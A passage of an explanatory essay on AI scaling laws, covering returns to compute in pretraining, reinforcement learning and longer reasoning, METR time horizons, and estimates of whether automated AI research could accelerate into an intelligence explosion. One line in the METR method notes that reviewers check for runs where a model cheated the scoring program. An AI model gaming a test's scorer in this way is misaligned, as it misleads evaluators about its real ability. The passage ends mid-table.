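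The gain from each tenfold increase in compute also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added a roughly fixed number of points to the score, and models pretrained on more games gained more points each time. The researchers found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. As the total compute budget grew, it also became better to use a larger share for reinforcement learning.

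### Longer reasoning, and Ord's comparison

A model can also use more compute after training, by reasoning longer before it answers. Toby Ord compared this with reinforcement learning, using two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Both charts plot the model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale.

In the chart for inference compute, a hundredfold increase raises the score from about 20% to 80%. In the chart for reinforcement learning, the line is half as steep, and a hundredfold increase raises the score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. In a later chart for o3, the successor to o1, the score rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which fits this estimate.

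We can also express this in odds, the ratio of successes to failures, as with playing strength in chess. Raising the success rate from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16. The odds grow as inference compute to the power of 0.6, and as reinforcement-learning compute to the power of 0.3. Both exponents are well below 1, and the first happens to be close to the historical exponent for chess.

The comparison is based on a few company charts. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the original pair, so Ord had to infer the range from the spacing of the marks. The two kinds of scaling also depend on each other. According to Ord, the largest benefit of early reinforcement learning was that it taught models to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. When Meta penalised Muse Spark for long thinking during training, the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens,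 and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again.

The 2026 experiments support the general shape of Ord's curves, in which each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. They give less support to a fixed exchange rate of 10,000 to 100. Shen and colleagues found that the slope for reinforcement learning changes with the amount of pretraining, so the exchange rate should change too.

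One result from Cheng and colleagues allows a rough check using another form of inference scaling, in which a model makes many separate attempts at each problem. On a planning task called BoxNet, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 34% and the trained one 51%. Extra attempts helped much more than training did, but they are useful only if there is a way to identify the right answer.

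Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more compute to match one step between generations of OpenAI's GPT models. This estimate is weaker because it assumes that a hundredfold increase in training is worth a thousandfold increase in inference, and one of the two sources for that assumption is Andy Jones's work on the board game Hex.

Developers could nevertheless scale up reinforcement learning at first with a relatively small increase in total training compute, because they started with so little of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used less than 4% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for one of its early reasoning models, according to Khatri and colleagues. At that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about a third to total training compute. Once the two stages use equal compute, a tenfold increase in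 reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord thinks one or two more tenfold increases in compute are feasible and expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. He guesses that extra compute will contribute about half as much to AI progress as it has so far, though he admits that a new way of using compute could take over, as has happened before.

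### Do the curves show weak returns?

By the usual measures, returns are clearly poor. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the Kaplan law implies that the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord points out that computer scientists rarely regard a problem as practical when the resources it requires grow so steeply. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the previous model, which cuts the loss by only 19% under the Kaplan law. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, but Ord argues that this shifts the curve without making it less steep. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also have steeply diminishing returns, since test scores rise only logarithmically.

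The main weakness of this argument is that there is no natural way to convert a fall in loss into a gain in usefulness. Suppose a model's loss falls by 0.05, roughly as much as Chinchilla's would have fallen with ten times the compute. The probability that the model assigns to a typical passage of 1,000 tokens then rises by a factor of e^50, or about 5×10^21. Measured by this probability, the returns to compute are enormously superlinear. Calling the new model 3% more useful because its loss is about 3% lower is no better justified than calling it 10^21 times as useful. Ord describes GPT-3's text as qualitatively better than GPT-2's, and accepts that the financial returns to compute could be much higher than the returns in accuracy.

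Revenue is one possible measure of usefulness. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and its revenue both roughly triple each year, which would make the elasticity about 1 if compute caused the revenue. In the thread with Tremlett, Ord says he thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute the company can afford, and he doesn't believe that ten times the compute in one year would have brought ten times the revenue. The charts can't show whether compute caused the revenue, because two quantities that grow at the same steady rate will always look proportional.

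Scaling experiments don't measure how much faster research goes when the loss falls, which is the number needed to assess the feedback loop. If the loop worked only through lower loss, the elasticities of its links would multiply, as in any chain of power laws. With the Kaplan exponent of 0.05, the link from lower loss to faster research would need an elasticity of 20 to bring the product up to 1, so halving the loss would have to make research a million times as fast. With the refitted exponent for reducible loss, the required elasticity is 5.6, and halving that loss would have to make research 49 times as fast. The second requirement is much less extreme, but scaling experiments can't confirm or refute that research meets either one.

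More effective compute can also feed the loop by letting a developer run more copies of the same model, and the number of copies grows almost in proportion. Ord's point about algorithms therefore matters less for a software loop than for a forecast of test scores. A steady threefold gain in efficiency each year may leave the scaling curve just as steep, but it makes the quantity in the growth equations grow exponentially. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so the same chips could run several times as many copies of a better model.

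### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular tasks sometimes stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply. Some researchers conclude that large models gain abilities that smaller ones lack entirely, which would mean that small experiments can't predict these abilities. Others argue that the underlying skill grows smoothly and the jump comes from how the test is scored.

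Scoring can certainly produce a jump. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right.

| Accuracy on each step | Share of whole tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Between 50% and 80% accuracy per step, the share solved stays close to zero, so a researcher who looked only at the right-hand column could easily miss the progress. Shen and colleagues score their chess puzzles this way, giving no credit for a solution with any wrong move.

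An experiment with game-playing programs, not language models, shows how much the choice of performance measure can matter. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained programs at Google DeepMind to play two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score did not rise smoothly enough with compute to extrapolate. The researchers then compared each pair of programs on the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated Elo ratings. The ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, and these trends held with up to 100 times more compute.

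Some irregularities remained even with better scoring. In Craftax, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every task has a scaling law.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar question about whether an ability is new. In the chess experiments, the trained model often chose the correct move on some hard puzzles where the earlier model had almost never chosen it. Cheng and colleagues found that 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 answers from the original model. But a strategy that a model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers, so the original model may already have used many of these strategies occasionally.

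Even if every jump came from how tasks were scored, some jumps would matter in practice. A program that almost works, or a proof with one false step, may be worth very little. For such work, an all-or-nothing score is more relevant, and a smooth fall in loss can bring a sudden rise in useful output. The time horizon, a related measure for released models, depends on finishing whole tasks.

### Where extrapolation begins

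Controlled experiments show that, for a fixed method and within the range tested, loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute increases. Researchers have less often tested how far this trend continues beyond that range.

In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the Hoffmann formula to the lower-compute runs in the original data and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The formula had described the whole data set well, but its predictions for the held-out runs were noticeably worse. Li and Maddison propose a formula based on a simplified model of the training process, which did better on their own runs across compute gaps of up to a thousandfold, though their largest model had only 2 billion parameters.

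| Experiment | Quantity predicted | Compute beyond the fitted range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Best model size | About 190 times the largest fixed budget | Chinchilla beat Gopher |
| Li and Maddison, Hoffmann formula | Loss | Up to 50 times | Worse than within the range |
| Li and Maddison, own formula | Loss | Up to 1,000 times | Better than the Hoffmann formula |
| Khatri and colleagues | Mathematics score after reinforcement learning | 2 to 3 times | Close |
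| Cheng and colleagues | Several scores after reinforcement learning | Nearly 2 times | Close in mathematics, less reliable in coding and planning |
| Zheng and colleagues | Elo in two video games | Up to 100 times | Close |

The evidence on how reinforcement learning scales in language models is much weaker than the evidence for pretraining. A forecast over another factor of 10,000 depends almost entirely on whether the curve is straight or S-shaped, and a test over a factor of two or three can rarely tell the two apart.

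Pretraining forecasts also go well beyond the published experiments. The largest runs of 2024 used around 2×10^26 operations, about 70,000 times the largest fixed budget of Hoffmann and colleagues. In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues noted that their supposedly straight trend line curved slightly, so forecasts based on small models differed from those based on large ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating such laws as local descriptions of the data rather than universal theorems.

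The fitted exponents are also specific to the training method used. Meta says that after rebuilding its pretraining method over nine months, it could match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. A curve fitted to the old method would not have predicted this gain. Some new algorithms may help more at larger scales, which would change the exponent as well as the position of the curve.

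A limited supply of text could have the opposite effect. The Hoffmann formula assumes that developers can always find more text, but Ord expects high-quality text for pretraining to run short. If it had run out at the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla, even an infinitely large model could have removed only about half of the remaining reducible loss, according to the refitted formula.

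## What released models show: compute, test scores and length of tasks

Scaling experiments hold the training method fixed, but developers of commercial models may change the algorithms, the data, the amount of compute and the kind of training all at once between releases. Records of released models therefore include gains from new methods that curves fitted to scaling experiments would not have predicted, but it is hard to tell from these records which change produced each gain.

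### Capability indices and training compute

Most tests are useful for only a few years, because older models fail nearly every question and newer ones answer nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's capability by finding the values that best fit the scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link the tests they took. However, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index is hard to interpret, because its units don't refer to anything outside it.

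A newsletter essay from Epoch AI draws capability as a straight line against training compute on a logarithmic scale. Better software moves the line towards lower compute, so a new model scores higher than an old one trained with the same compute. The essay calls this picture oversimplified. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so researchers can place few recent models on such a chart.

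Models trained with similar amounts of compute can get very different test scores. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, an exam-style test. From this and similar comparisons, the essay infers that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. It also notes a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

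The index has also risen faster lately, at least for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's scores had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. The uncertainty range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the index follows the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its speed means squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute, for example from tenfold to a hundredfold. Extra chips could hardly supply such a jump, so either software improved much faster or the index does not follow the logarithm very closely.

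A high index score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the index, but none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Altman's logarithm

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly training compute, data and inference compute. The objection from diminishing returns rests on this relationship, which Altman described while he was raising very large sums to buy more compute.

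Altman's first observation, that intelligence follows the logarithm of resources, is a fair summary of the evidence for models built with the same software. Test scores in the scaling experiments often rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute. The observation fails over several years, because it implies that gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 are about equally intelligent. Altman's second observation, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, allows for this. The two observations are consistent if intelligence follows the logarithm of effective compute rather than of physical resources.

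Whether any such law is true depends on the scale used for intelligence, as it did with Elo ratings in chess. One argument for the logarithmic scale is that it gives the simplest description of test results. When compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the share of questions that models answer correctly tends to follow a symmetrical S-curve, and the curves for different tests have broadly similar widths. On an ordinary scale, the curves are lopsided and much wider for harder tests. Psychologists use the same kind of S-curve for questions in human intelligence tests.

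Critics reply that test designers produce this shape by choosing questions that current models mostly fail but future ones should be able to answer. The curves might therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving.

Even if the S-curves are real, they do not establish that returns are logarithmic. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 10% to 90% while effective compute grows tenfold. The odds of a correct answer rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Measured in odds, performance has grown as compute to the power of 1.9, faster than compute itself. On the index, the same result is a fixed gain in points.

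Altman's third observation, listed with the other two in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly*, is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". If intelligence I is log R, where R is resources, and value grows as e^(sI), then value equals R^s, which is already superlinear if s is above 1. Super-exponential value grows faster still. If value were e^(I²), for example, its elasticity with respect to resources would be 2 log R, which rises with R. Altman's post therefore combines diminishing returns in intelligence with increasing returns in value. However, value to society differs from the speed of AI research, and neither can be inferred from a test score.

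### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures capability in a unit that people already understand. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement has four steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version from January 2026 has 228 of them.
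2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task.
3. Each AI model attempts each task six times, using software tools. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

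The curve, as Nguyen and Fithian write it, is:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model's 50% success rate at its horizon is an average, and its success rate on individual tasks of that length can vary widely. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours on every attempt, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

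The 50% horizon can be misleading for work that has to be right. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the task length models can complete 80% of the time is about five times shorter than the length they can complete 50% of the time. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 12 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

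### How fast horizons have grown

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates the horizon at 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026, she had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

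METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is well above Cotra's median prediction, though the update used a different set of tasks.

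| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, measured in January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, measured in January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first three periods in the table overlap, so the rows are not all separate measurements. Still, growth since 2023 has clearly been faster than the long-run average. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so cheaply. A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) in November 2026 is a little longer than 89 days, but still only about half the long-run figure.

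The shape of the curve matters for the growth equations, as well as its speed. METR compared three trends for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This is evidence against singular growth in horizons over those years, but weaker evidence about the years since, when the doubling time got shorter.

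### Limits of the task set

The choice of tasks affects the trend. For the January 2026 version of its test, METR removed 15 of the original tasks, added 73 and updated 53. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the models compared were the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

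Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the length of the rest. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update included much longer tasks to address this.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. METR fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 26 models on the 228 tasks and fitted a flexible curve instead, which predicted results on held-out tasks better. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both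 are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, which could explain part of the faster growth in that period. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

The tasks are also cleaner than most real work. The instructions are complete, a program scores the result, and the people METR times know no more about the background than a new employee would. In its original paper, METR found that models performed much worse on "messier" tasks. It later found that their success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking it.

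The November update added tests of judgment, and models did poorly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research requires deciding what to measure and which arguments are sound, so these failures are more relevant to the feedback loop than another doubling of the time horizon on tasks with checkable answers would be.

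*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons with data from inside AI companies. It converts index scores into 80% horizons and finds them 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. METR expects horizons to vary over several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, which makes a large gap in level less surprising. Naam's more serious point is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the converted one between June and October 2026. If that continues, the doubling time on METR's tasks will overstate the pace of improvement in research, just as the horizons overstate the current level.

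### Small errors and long tasks

Horizons can grow quickly even when accuracy barely changes. Sinha and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes diminishing returns partly an illusion. As in the earlier example of a 20-step task, suppose that a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, its chance of finishing is pⁿ, so the 50% horizon in steps is:

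n = log 0.5 / log p ≈ 0.69/ε

Here ε is the error rate per step, 1−p. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. Progress would seem to have stalled on a test of single steps, but a user who needed whole tasks done would see a large improvement.

This explains why horizons can grow exponentially while test scores level off, but it does not make returns to compute superlinear. If the error rate falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is compute, the horizon grows in proportion to C^a, which is superlinear only if a is above 1.

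| Exponent a | Horizon with twice the compute | Compute needed for ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1.1 times | about 400,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 3.2 times |

The first row uses the exponent for reducible loss from the refitted Hoffmann formula. It is only a reference point, because loss on ordinary text is not the same as errors in a long programming task. If the two did shrink at the same rate, compute alone would have produced far less than the measured growth in horizons.

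METR's data fit the simple model only roughly. With a constant chance of error per step, an AI's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR measured about a fifth. GPT-5's failures on tasks near its horizon also don't look like random slips, which would have been spread fairly evenly. It always solved some of these tasks and never solved others. Some tasks are beyond an AI's ability, and making fewer slips won't help with those. The simple model also assumes that mistakes are final, but a programmer or an AI agent can often notice an error and correct it.

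In the formula, n grows without limit as ε approaches zero. This fits Ord's point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, not unlimited intelligence.

### Separating compute from software

To find the returns to compute, researchers have to estimate how much of the growth in horizons compute caused. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker attributed about 46% of that growth to software in 2025 and the rest to compute, using a statistical model of released AI systems. Models of this kind use each system's training compute, capability and release date. In a simple version, the logarithm of the horizon rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of compute and by another fixed amount, attributed to software, with each year that passes.

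The split greatly affects the estimated returns. Suppose training compute grew fourfold a year while horizons grew 3.6 times a year, the average for 2019 to 2025. All three rows in the next table match those growth rates.

| Elasticity of horizon to compute | Yearly growth from compute | Yearly growth from software | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.5 times | 1.04 times | 3% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.8 times | 46% |
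| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 2.4 times | 68% |

A 46% share for software therefore implies an elasticity of about 0.5, which is clearly sublinear. At the more recent pace, with horizons growing tenfold a year, the elasticity would be 1.7 if all the growth were attributed to compute, but 0.9 if software's share were still 46%. A chart of horizons against training compute could then look superlinear even though compute itself had diminishing returns.

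The 46% is very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate, in a figure listed by Epoch AI, that software cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 40. If compute grows fourfold a year, software's share over that interval could be anywhere from a third to nearly three quarters. The author's personal best guess in the same newsletter essay is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

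The main difficulty is that AI companies have raised more money each year and spent it on chips, researchers and training data at the same time. Because compute has risen steadily over time, a statistical model that attributes more of the progress to compute and less to the passage of time, or the reverse, can fit the data almost as well. Only AI models that depart from this trend help to separate the two effects, such as an old and a new model trained with equal compute. Such pairs are rare and can mislead. For example, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, an xAI model released about a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If software improved that much every month, it would improve 240-million-fold in a year.

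Many estimates also assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time, although some have better algorithms and data than others. Epoch AI reports Whitfill's argument that correcting for this could lower one published growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Estimates can also overstate efficiency when a small model learns from a larger one's output and nobody counts the compute that went into the larger model. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress, but there is too little public data on how much compute it uses.

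A deeper problem is that some software improvements work better at larger scales. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, researchers compared a modern version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network called an LSTM. For the same result, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3×10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a saving of more than 20,000 times, but the experiments stopped at 10^18, so that figure is mostly extrapolation. If it is even roughly right, a company that kept the same algorithm and bought more chips would seem to be making rapid progress in software. That progress would come from the extra chips, not new research, so a loop running on fixed hardware could not repeat it.

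Better data may account for much of the rest, and data can improve without more compute. This distinction matters for forecasts based on the record. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the growth of time horizons to estimate how quickly AI is becoming able to do research tasks.

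## Estimates of the returns to AI research

The record of released models gives rough growth rates for AI software, but whether automated research would speed up depends on how much research that growth took. Researchers estimate the returns to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of an output, such as software efficiency, by the growth rate of research input. Automated research would speed up if r exceeds 1.

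Forethought explains the threshold with an invented example in which one AI system writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the first three last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many would occur within eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is about 0.6 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

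### Chips: harder ideas but high returns

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found rising research effort and falling research productivity (the percentage growth per researcher) everywhere they looked. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier draft, puts the decline in productivity for chips at about 6.8% a year.

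These figures imply a high r, although they might suggest that a feedback loop in chip research would fade. Chip density kept doubling every two years, a constant growth rate of 35% a year according to the American Economic Association. Growth per researcher fell by 6.8% a year, so the number of researchers must have risen by about 6.8% a year to keep growth constant. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5.

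Both statements are true because productivity in this sense falls whenever constant growth requires more researchers, even if only a few more. Keeping chips improving at a constant rate required about 15% more researchers every two years. A fixed workforce could not have kept up that pace, so ideas were getting harder to find. But if each doubling of output also doubled research labour, that labour would grow by 100% when the next doubling needed only 15% more.

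The figure of 5 is probably too high for a loop that adds only labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Bloom and colleagues measured research input in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. Forethought cites similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, and warns that both may be somewhat too high.

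Chips are also unusual, because in the economy as a whole, research effort has grown faster than output per person, which implies an r below 1. The general finding that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle what would happen in AI, so researchers have to estimate r for AI software itself.

### Estimates for AI software

Most later work builds on the estimates that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) made in *Estimating Idea Production*. In computer vision, the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard halved about every nine months. They compared this with growth in the number of researchers in the field and got an r of 1.4. Their central estimates of r for other kinds of software were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems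 (a type of logic puzzle).

The chess estimate, 0.83 before rounding, is the lowest of the five and has the narrowest range. Chess programs have ratings for every version, so researchers can follow progress over time, whereas for most of AI they have only one average growth rate. Chess programs may be close to perfect play, which would make further gains unusually hard, and developing them has little in common with training a language model. Even so, the estimate is below the threshold and is based on some of the best data available.

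In a report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also give a very rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for problems with large data sets became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Their best guess for AI software is an r between 1 and 4, before adjusting for fixed hardware.

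Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI later applied the method of Erdil and colleagues to three fields of AI, using publications to measure research input. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted the computer vision estimate for the case where AI does all the research. Tadepalli measured research input by staff growth at leading AI companies instead of counts of researchers or papers.

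| Estimate | What it compares | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs and research effort | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Training efficiency in computer vision and number of researchers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Judgement based on several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | The computer vision estimate, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
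| Ho and Whitfill | Language models and publications | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision and publications | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning and publications | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency on fixed tasks and company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli are 95% intervals, those for computer vision and for Ho and Whitfill are 90% intervals, and the other two are based on judgement. Only the range for language models lies entirely above the threshold of 1. Eth and Davidson's range starts at 1, and no range lies entirely below it.

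Most of the central values are a little above 1, but they are far from independent. Davidson and Houlden start from a result by Erdil and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill use the same method on similar data, and Tadepalli's figure for efficiency relies partly on the same studies of language models and computer vision. An error in the shared data or equation would affect nearly all of them.

Davidson and Houlden's figure also depends heavily on judgement, as their steps show.

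| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new algorithms that work only on larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The adjustments first nearly triple the estimate and then cut it by 70%. The result is close to the starting value only because several large guesses happen to cancel. Davidson and Houlden use a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6 for the starting value of r (so a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2), which gives about a 60% chance that r starts above 1. They call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

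### Efficiency and the share of tasks AI can do

Most of these estimates use an equation in which research labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The same objection applies to replacing a capable AI with many copies of a weaker one.

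Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. If a model writes better code with the same compute, Tadepalli counts this as a gain in efficiency, treating better work on a task as equivalent to more work on it.

An intelligence explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough, because research needs all of its tasks done. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for its share of the tasks, but research is still limited by how fast people do the others. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, a team that still has to do half the tasks itself can produce at most 5.9 times as much research as it could without AI, even with unlimited AI labour on the other half. If only capability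 improves, the same number of AI workers, running on the same compute, has to cover more and more tasks. Research output can then never exceed what the people and the existing AI workers could produce together.

In symbols, there are two returns, and each must be above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The parameter σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. It is zero if no substitution is possible, and it must be below 1 in the model. λ and β have their usual meanings. The efficiency returns correspond to the r of the earlier estimates, applied to the cost of running AI. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

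Tadepalli calculates the efficiency returns from two growth rates. The work that AI does per unit of compute on a fixed task grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these rates, expressed as continuous rates of 0.92 and 0.86, is 1.07. Each doubling of research input therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling in efficiency needed to keep growth steady.

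The 0.92 figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. The last column of the table shows the returns each estimate would give on its own.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Weight | Growth in a year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after removing hardware gains | 1/2 | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Compute for training language models to a fixed standard | 1/6 | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
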